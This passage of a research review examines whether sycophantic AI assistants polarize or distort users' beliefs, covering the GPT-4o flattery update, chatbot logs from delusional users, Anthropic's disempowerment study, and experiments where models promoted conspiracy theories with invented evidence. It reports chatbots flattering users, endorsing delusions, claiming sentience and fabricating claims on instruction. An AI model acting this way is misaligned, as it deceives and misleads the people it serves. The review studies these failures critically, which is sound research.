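The results for these tasks are too imprecise to be reassuring. The researchers classed all four, along with four others, as moral. Across those eight tasks, the ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. It reduced the gap by 0.16 on the other 22 tasks, but the difference between the two reductions could also be chance. The more sycophantic assistant widened the gap on the moral tasks by 0.08, again within the range of chance.

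The results for any single task are even less informative. Only about 170 people did each task in each condition, so the margin of error is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Support for the bill did not diverge significantly, but an effect in either direction as large as the experiment's average could have gone undetected.

An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* described the effect as depolarization, while the October 2026 version calls it convergence. The newer word is better because two people who move closer on how many barrels of water a farmer should save have not become less politically polarized. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity is at stake.

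### Assistants compared with web search

Experiments with political topics have mostly compared assistants with search engines, which the gun owner would probably use if he had no assistant.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with 115 Americans. Participants researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, and then wrote a short essay. Some used a web search page and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, so any difference had to come from how people used them.

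People's questions were more one-sided with the chatbot than with web search. The share of questions that fitted a person's view exceeded the share that went against it by 15 to 16 percentage points with the chatbot and by about 1 point with web search. People may type a neutral phrase into a search box but argue with a chatbot as they would with a person. Yet the two groups' attitudes changed by about the same amount, and their essays were equally one-sided. The balanced documents may have offset the effect of the slanted questions.

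The one worrying difference appeared afterwards, when everyone read two new articles, one on each side. People in all groups agreed more with the article that fitted their own view, but this gap was about twice as large among those who had used the chatbot. They may have become less open to contrary evidence, which matters more for identity-protective belief than a small change in attitude. But each group had only about 40 people, and nobody has shown that the result holds with current assistants.

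Web search was also less neutral than the comparison suggests. Search users asked balanced questions, but on average they opened 4.5 articles that fitted their view and 3.3 that went against it. A chatbot that summarises all the documents removes the choice of which ones to read.

In a second experiment, the researchers slanted the chatbot towards or against the participant's view. The excess of one-sided questions was 43 points with the agreeable version, compared with 16 with the neutral version. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in the participant's original direction on a six-point scale with the agreeable version, and did not change on average with the neutral version. The evidence for that difference was borderline. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomized.

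Participants noticed when the chatbot was slanted against them, but they did not rate the agreeable version as significantly more biased than the neutral one. This is some evidence against the theory that users expect sycophancy and correct for it, because it is hard to correct for a slant without noticing it. These participants had less experience with chatbots than people have now, so they may have been easier to fool.

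A much larger study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In it, 1,147 British residents researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements.

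Doing research with either the chatbot or search made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about the same amount. The chatbot users finished slightly faster, in about 18 minutes compared with 20. Both groups also became slightly more progressive on the topics they had researched.

This is good evidence against a large difference, but it does not show that the two tools are equivalent. The researchers decided in advance to treat an effect between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13, which extends beyond those limits. Doing any research had an effect of 0.26, so the two tools could differ by up to half that amount.

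In separate studies with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This suggests that an agreeable assistant can still inform people about politics, which fits the gains in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

But averages like these can miss divergence between groups. Suppose half of the participants believe a false claim about immigration and half reject it. If an agreeable chatbot moves the believers up by a point and the rejecters down by a point, average belief doesn't change, but the groups are now two points further apart. The study's measure of extremism could also miss this kind of change, because it counted people whose political views crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who went from mildly to strongly opposing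 immigration would not have counted. To detect amplification, the researchers would have to compare people by their initial beliefs, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

Search engines have also changed since these studies. Many now put an AI-written summary above the links, and many assistants search the web. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared news from ChatGPT with news from Google News and found more partisan bias in Google News, though the chatbot's news had the problems named in the title. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined 397 political conversations with a chatbot for changes in people's knowledge and confidence. It concluded that the chatbot's explanations mattered less than people's engagement and their political efficacy (roughly, their confidence that they can understand and influence politics).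 If so, users could learn very different amounts from the same balanced answer.

### Why the two groups of experiments seem to disagree

Experiments in which researchers told an assistant to agree with people have found that it makes them more extreme, more certain or less willing to apologise, while experiments with ordinary assistants have found convergence or no difference. Much of this disagreement disappears when both kinds of experiment are used to compare an ordinary assistant with no assistant. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity in Rathje and colleagues' study of gun control, and the ordinary assistant did not make choices diverge in the 30 tasks.

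The choice of comparison can reverse the apparent result. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between opposite-leaning groups was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the ordinary one, but neither assistant drove people apart compared with no assistant. Without the group that decided alone, the experiment would have seemed to show that sycophancy drives people apart. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had no such group. This explanation is well supported, but it can't account for every result. Rathje and colleagues did have a control group, and their agreeable chatbots still made attitudes slightly more extreme.

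Those chatbots may have been more one-sided. In the 30 tasks, convergence weakened as the share of supporting arguments rose, both between the two assistants and from task to task. A straight line through the two assistants' results suggests that choices would start to diverge once about 80% of the arguments supported the user. The more sycophantic assistant was at 77%. Nobody has tested whether the line stays straight beyond that, or measured the chatbots from the two groups of experiments on the same scale. So the share of supporting arguments matters, but we don't know whether it explains all of the disagreement between the two groups.

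The results also depend on what researchers measure. Among the same people in the same conversations, the more sycophantic assistant barely changed the gap in choices but widened the gap in confidence. Rathje and colleagues likewise found a larger effect on certainty than on extremity. People may feel surer of themselves but remain careful about acting on it, particularly when a mistake could cost them money. Rewarded choices, like those in experiments that pay partisans for correct answers, may show what people do when they benefit from being accurate. Nobody has varied the payment while keeping the assistant the same, so the role of money is still a guess.

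The strength of people's opinions could also explain some of the difference. Few people have firm views on how to split 100 hours of training between two imaginary horses, and the participants had formed their leaning only moments before the chat. In the model, people who are less sure of their own view give the assistant more weight, which produces more convergence. The gun owner has held his view of carry laws for years, so a short chat would probably move him less in either direction. The smaller convergence on moral tasks is weak evidence for this, but it could be due to chance.

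These experiments have not tested identity, the explanation that matters most here. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* comes closer by having Democrats and Republicans pick an issue that mattered to them and describe their position in their own words. A direct test could reuse the bill about incomes and inflation. Some participants would read that both parties wrote it, others that their own party did, and others that the opposing party did. Within each group, participants would decide alone, with an ordinary assistant or with a more sycophantic one. If identity changes the effect of assistants, the ordinary assistant should bring people closer together on the bipartisan bill, but bring them less close, or even push them apart, when they read that only one party wrote it.

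## Records of real use

In real conversations, assistants sometimes endorse plainly false beliefs, and users of at least one assistant rated conversations with this kind of problem higher than others. But the clearest cases involve delusions and personal relationships, not beliefs people hold because their group does. Records of conversations also cannot show what users would have believed without the assistant.

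### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its assessment was early, and it didn't report a test that removed one change at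 a time, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, asked experts to try the model, and given it to a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but the users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

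The trial with users is the part of this episode most relevant to whether people reward agreement, because it compared two versions of a real product. It suggests that people who hadn't asked for flattery liked a model that flattered them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no preference for the more sycophantic of two assistants. However, OpenAI gave no figures, and users may have liked something else about the update.

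They may also have liked it only at first. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer more personalization, including a choice of default personalities. Neither change would correct slanted evidence. The gun owner could be satisfied for years with an assistant that always took his club's side on carry laws.

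### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, which set off a larger wave of posts.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 of these posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% objected that OpenAI had no right to take it away or had done so unfairly. Each post could count towards two reasons.

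Smaller studies of the first protest also found attachment in many posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) classified 150 posts and found emotional attachment or dependency in 38% of the English ones and 78% of the Japanese ones.

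The protesters wanted a familiar and warm assistant, not necessarily one that agreed with them about facts. They also weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm also made it more likely to accept users' false beliefs, so a company that gave the protesters what they wanted might unintentionally increase sycophancy.

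The posts can't show how common this preference is. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. Users who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to post under the hashtag.

### Conversations with people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some submitted their conversations through an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. One user came to believe they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

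The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model then applied the codes to every message, and human judges checked some of its decisions. The table gives the average share of the chatbot's messages that received a code, and how often most of the judges agreed with the model when it had applied that code:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Judges agreed |
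|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Called the user or their ideas hugely important | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismissed evidence against the user's view | 2.7% | Not checked |

The chatbots clearly affirmed these users a great deal and often endorsed their delusions. It's less clear how often they escalated by telling users that their ideas were hugely important. The judges rejected most of the examples of this that they checked, and the people applying this code often disagreed with each other, so 37.5% is probably much too high.

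The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, and users did so in 15.5% of theirs. This could mean that the chatbots were drawing users further into delusion, but chatbots also tend to write longer messages, which gives them more room to endorse a delusion.

Dismissing contrary evidence is the behaviour closest to motivated reasoning and the one we know least about. Its low rate may only mean that users rarely brought up contrary evidence. In one log, a user who believed the chatbot was sentient showed it articles, and comments from people they knew, suggesting it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

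Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Claims of sentience by the chatbot predicted conversations at least 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send and receive them.

The logs can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, because the researchers chose people who had already been harmed. The logs also have no comparison group, so chatbots may affirm ordinary users in 65% of messages too. About 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model involved GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period.

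### Why delusions are a poor guide to group beliefs

Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. That could also describe a committed partisan's view of gun laws, but the social incentives are very different. A gun owner's belief about permitless carry helps him get on with his friends, who share it. Someone who announces that they have invented faster-than-light travel is likely to lose friends, and Moore and colleagues report that some participants' delusions badly damaged their relationships and careers.

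Another difference is that the inventor may hear agreement only from the chatbot, which could make its agreement unusually powerful. The gun owner already hears agreement at the club every week, so an assistant's may add little. But there are many real studies on guns, and an assistant could select the ones that support his view.

Evidence about whether chatbots cause delusions therefore can't replace evidence about whether they distort ordinary political beliefs, or vice versa. A chatbot might drive some vulnerable people into delusions but have hardly any effect on political beliefs, or it might slant the evidence on gun laws for millions of people without making any of them delusional.

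### A week of conversations with Claude

Anthropic has studied a much broader sample of conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's value judgements, or leading the user to act against their own values. For example, Claude might misinform the gun owner about carry laws, tell him whether safety matters more than the right to carry, or write a letter to the town council that he sends without considering whether he agrees with it.

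They mostly measured the potential for these harms, on a scale from none to severe, because a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, as when someone acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since users may act on a belief without mentioning it to Claude.

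When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually validated what the user already thought and rarely invented claims outright. Most of these users sought validation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew over the conversation. This resembles the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, although the researchers who studied Claude found it by looking at conversations that had already gone wrong.

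The figures are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Errors also matter more when the problem is rare. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 severe cases in the sample. If the classifier had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in every 2,000, about 750 of those cases would be false alarms.

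A more important problem for this report is that the severe category covers things like confirming a delusion or fabricating information. A slanted answer about permitless carry would be moderate at most, like validating questionable beliefs or giving biased information. About 5% of conversations about society and culture had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% for software development. But the 5% includes conversations in which people asked Claude for moral verdicts or had it make decisions for them, so it isn't an estimate of how often Claude misleads people about contested facts.

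Some of the conversations involved contested facts. In one group of severe cases, Claude endorsed false claims about vaccine safety, HIV and other medical subjects, and became less cautious when users pushed back. The classifier would probably miss a slanted answer about carry laws unless it had access to the research the answer left out.

### How users rated the conversations

Sharma and McCain's team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

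Users who had actually adopted distorted beliefs also gave higher ratings than average. Those who had acted against their own values gave much lower ratings, partly because the researchers identified them by signs such as expressions of regret. The high ratings from users with distorted beliefs are a serious problem for any company that relies on ratings to catch errors. A user may soon find out that sending a message to an ex-girlfriend was a mistake, but may never find out that a belief is false, and so will go on thinking the conversation was helpful.

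The ratings don't show that users liked the distortion itself. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more honest one. Most conversations are never rated, and the users who leave ratings may not be typical.

A company's training also doesn't have to reward whatever gets a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best answer. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, so the preference model didn't show the apparent bias in users' ratings.

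Among the rated conversations, disempowering ones became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

### How many people are exposed

A small share of conversations can still involve a lot of people. Surveys cited by Moore and colleagues found that 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship. Anthropic estimated that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. The surveys and the estimate cover different assistants and somewhat different uses, but they could easily both be right. Someone who has asked a chatbot for support once counts in a survey, even if their other hundred conversations were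 about something else.

The same could be true of politics. If the gun owner asks about carry laws once before an election, that conversation is a tiny part of his use of the assistant, but it may be the one that affects his vote. These surveys covered emotional uses, so they don't measure how many people ask about contested facts.

### What users would otherwise have believed

Suppose the gun owner's conversations show that he was unsure about permitless carry in March and certain by June, and that the assistant agreed with him throughout. The records wouldn't show whether the assistant or a speaker at the club convinced him.

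These records also don't show that users come back for agreement. Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether people whom Claude had validated returned sooner or more often. The length of the delusional conversations doesn't measure whether users came back, and the #keep4o posts show loyalty to a model but not that agreement caused it.

Companies could get closer to an answer through their own product tests. When OpenAI tried its April update on a small number of users, it looked at their ratings and how they used ChatGPT. If it had assigned the update at random and also asked users of both the old and new versions what they believed about a few contested facts, before the test and some weeks later, it could have compared how the two groups' beliefs changed.

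## Experiments on presenting unwelcome evidence without provoking defensiveness

People usually shift their beliefs towards accurate evidence even when it goes against their side, though often not as far as they should. Researchers have tried to make such evidence easier to accept by changing its wording, its source or what it seems to imply, with mixed results. In conversations with AI, the facts seem to matter more than how they are presented.

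An honest assistant will sometimes have to tell the gun owner that a study contradicts his view. He may react defensively, treating the study as an attack on himself or his club and looking for a way to dismiss it. He may also stop asking such questions. Most experiments have measured only whether people change their minds. Few have measured whether people go on to seek out and weigh evidence they would rather avoid, though their willingness to do so would affect every later question the gun owner asks.

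### Whether corrections backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. They gave students a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion, and added a correction to some copies. Conservatives who read the correction were more convinced that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. The result became widely known as the backfire effect.

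Identity-protective cognition can occur without a backfire effect. In the earlier example, the gun owner stays 20% sure that permitless carry raises violent crime if he dismisses an unwelcome study, when a fair reading would take him to 43%. The study would backfire only if he counted it as evidence for the opposite conclusion. With a likelihood ratio of 1/2, for example, he would fall to 11%.

The original evidence was also thin. According to *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, a post on the blog Graph Paper Diaries, the first experiment had 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. The backfire result therefore depended on about 33 people, only some of whom read the correction.

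Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. No correction backfired. In a 2016 interview with Poynter, a journalism institute, they said that people across the political spectrum had moved at least part of the way towards the facts. They did not reject the research on motivated reasoning, because people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the opposing political side.

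That asymmetry can push people apart without any backfire. Suppose the gun-control volunteer starts 80% sure that permitless carry raises violent crime and the gun owner starts 20% sure. If both give the study its proper ratio of 3, she rises to 92%, he rises to 43%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 49. If she uses 3 but he uses only 1.5, he rises to 27% and the gap grows to 65 points, even though he has moved in the direction the evidence supports.

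Facts can also shift beliefs that are central to a group. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information made Republicans more confident in US elections and more likely to believe that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. Earlier attempts had failed, and researchers may have blamed resistance for failures that were partly due to weak information. Republicans may also have had less reason to defend claims of fraud after their candidate won in 2024.

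### Making the evidence less threatening

One method is self-affirmation, which reminds people of something else they value about themselves before they see unwelcome evidence. The theory is that people resist such evidence partly to keep seeing themselves as good and sensible, so the reminder should make the evidence less threatening. Researchers typically ask people to choose a value such as friendship and write about a time when it mattered to them. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) found that students who had done a similar exercise were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment.

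The method has had little effect in later political research. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons et al., 2022) brought together experiments by several research teams on factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and hostility between parties. The teams found this consistently, though they used different exercises. An assistant therefore probably wouldn't get the gun owner to read a table more fairly by first asking him to write about his daughter. Agreeing with him first may not help either, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones.

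Changing who presents the evidence has worked better. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan and colleagues (2010) studied 1,538 Americans' views of a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read arguments from invented experts whose photographs and publications suggested their cultural values. Opinion was more divided when each expert took the side expected of someone with those values, and less divided when the experts swapped sides.

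Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people are more persuaded by a source that shares their politics. They used a proposal that conservatives were likely to dislike, a tax on meat to reduce greenhouse gases from livestock. In the first of two experiments, 651 Americans said how willing they would be to promote the tax. About two weeks later, they read the same message in favour of it, attributed to a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation. Across the two experiments, matching the source to the reader's politics made the message more persuasive, and a feeling of shared identity with the source helped explain the effect.

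It is less clear that a friendly messenger works by removing a threat. If it did, the messenger should matter most to people whose politics are central to how they see themselves, but Carpenter and Cruz found this pattern only inconsistently. Trust could also explain the results. A conservative may reasonably assume that a conservative organisation has considered the drawbacks she cares about, and an expert who argues against his own side's usual position seems less likely to be repeating slogans. The meat tax experiments also measured support for a policy, so they don't show that people read factual evidence more accurately.

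Another method separates a fact from the policy people associate with it. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) asked 3,000 people in the United States and England to judge the same evidence about climate change. Some had first read about tighter limits on carbon emissions and others about geoengineering, which means using technology to cool the planet or remove carbon from the air. People with opposing cultural values disagreed less about the evidence if they had read about geoengineering.

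Kahan's model predicts this kind of result and simple confirmation bias does not, because reading about geoengineering did not change people's earlier beliefs about the climate. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, found a similar pattern. When the proposed remedy was regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted scientists' forecast of rising temperatures, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Still, an assistant that picked a remedy to suit each user would be slanting its answer unless it also mentioned the other remedies.

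The last method is to acknowledge the other person's view. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues used a computer model to identify wording that makes people seem willing to engage with those who disagree. People who write this way acknowledge what the other person has said, hedge their own claims and point out areas of agreement. Wikipedia editors who did this received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. When the researchers taught people to write this way, readers rated their messages as more persuasive and were keener to work with the writers.

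But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Listen for a change* (2025) reports a field experiment on a related skill, listening well to someone before and while trying to persuade them. Good listening improved people's opinion of the persuader and made them think more about the message, but a personal story changed their attitudes just as much without the listening. So a receptive manner may keep a conversation going without making people more likely to change their minds.

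### Conversations about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that an AI can change entrenched beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, and the model responded to the evidence they had given. The rest talked to it about an unrelated topic. The conversations about conspiracies reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end up at about 64. The effect was still present two months later and also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

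Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a set of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a formal warning about the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. The corrected data, released that September, cover 2,094 people, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The main result hardly changed. Nyhan, who co-discovered the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

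Many conspiracy theories, such as the belief that the moon landing was faked, have little to do with a person's group. Election fraud is a better test of identity-protective belief because many Republicans hear the claim from leaders and friends. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election and had an AI fact-check the claim each person put forward. Their confidence in the claim fell more than that of people who had an unrelated conversation or just read that the claim was wrong. It fell most among those who had been most confident, although they also had the most room to fall.

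*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports similar results from the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt had been faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Among 789 people, those who discussed their theory with an AI believed it less afterward, by 0.38 standard deviations, than those who had an unrelated chat or read a fact sheet. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to beliefs deeply tied to religion and ethnicity.

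These results count against the idea that people can't take in evidence that threatens their group, but they don't show that identity makes no difference. Showing that would require giving people equally strong evidence against a belief they held just as strongly but didn't share with their group, and none of these experiments did so.

### Whether facts or manner do the work

When an AI argues with someone about a conspiracy theory, its patience, its politeness or the fact that it never gloats could explain why people listen. *Just the facts* tested these possibilities by giving 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. In one version, the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, and in another they asked people to debate it. In others, the AI was concise or offered information without trying to persuade. The AI still persuaded people in every version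 except the one in which the researchers told it not to present any counterevidence.

This is strong evidence that facts are necessary. It is weaker evidence that manner makes no difference, because the AI was probably polite in every version, and no version paired good evidence with rudeness. The gun owner might well stop reading if an assistant called him gullible, even if its studies were good.

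The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people thinking that a machine is impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in an experiment with 955 people that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that such conversations work despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI. An assistant's reputation for neutrality may therefore be less of an advantage than it seems.

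Appealing to people's values has not helped much either. In the experiments on election fraud, Hopkins and colleagues compared conversations tailored to each person's information with ones tailored to their values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them, but both also included a fact-check of the person's own claim, which may explain most of the effect. The comparison with the fact sheet after the Trump shooting suggests that answering someone's own reasons works better than giving everyone the same facts, though that difference is still more about which information people get than how kindly they get it.

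*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, reports contrary evidence from an AI that imitated canvassers who change minds by swapping personal stories instead of arguing. The experiment randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk to the AI about immigration or about smartphones. The conversations about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and five weeks later a reduction of about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale remained. In the deep-canvassing transcripts, attitudes changed most where the AI had asked about the person's experience and then told an immigrant's story. Exchanges that only gave information didn't predict any change.

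The two sets of results probably differ because one concerns prejudice and the other a factual belief. Prejudice is a feeling about people, and a story can show what someone's life is like, but one person's story is weak evidence about whether an election was stolen. The transcript analysis also shows only a correlation, and people who were already softening may have been more willing to talk about their own experience. If the gun owner asks what a carry law does to violent crime, a moving story about a shooting victim might change his attitude to guns, but it would tell him almost nothing about the law's effect.

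Some evidence suggests that warmth makes criticism easier to accept, but it mostly concerns how people feel about the critic. Warmth may bring the gun owner back for another conversation, but specific evidence matters more for changing a factual belief. Warmth can also get in the way of providing that evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm were more likely to go along with users' false beliefs.

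### Using the same method to promote falsehoods

If people respond to facts, true claims might be expected to have an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that they don't have much of one. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI told to argue either against the theory or for it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale:

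| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet GPT-4o moved people about as far toward believing a theory as away from it, and removing its safeguards made almost no difference. When arguing for a theory, the AI often invented evidence, which people can't easily check during a conversation. Participants seem to have responded to claims that looked factual, whether or not they were true.

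Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected its power to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory at all. In some of these it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But when it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as in the slanted answers about permitless carry. A rule against false statements is therefore only a partial protection, as Chandra and colleagues also found in their simulations.

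GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. GPT-5.2 did this even though it, like the other newer models tested, had permission to invent evidence. This shows that a company can build a capable assistant that resists such an instruction, but capability alone doesn't produce the resistance, since three other leading models of the time usually complied.

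These experiments also show that a less popular AI can be about as persuasive as a more popular one. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. But the AI that argued against the conspiracy moved people about as far towards its conclusion. Participants judged the two about equally impartial, whereas those in Rathje and colleagues' study considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased. This may be because the participants here were unsure from the start, so neither answer contradicted a settled view.

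The main limit on what the experiments show about identity is that someone who is 50% sure of a theory has little invested in it. Political affiliation didn't reliably predict how much people changed their beliefs, but it might have if the researchers had asked committed partisans about a belief their party cares about.

The false beliefs were at least easy to undo. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and participants were told that the researchers had deceived them. Nobody would tell a gun owner who had spent months with a slanted assistant that it was slanted.

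In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who talked to an AI that argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. AIs that argued for a theory had a much smaller effect on posts, even when they changed people's beliefs just as much. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation.

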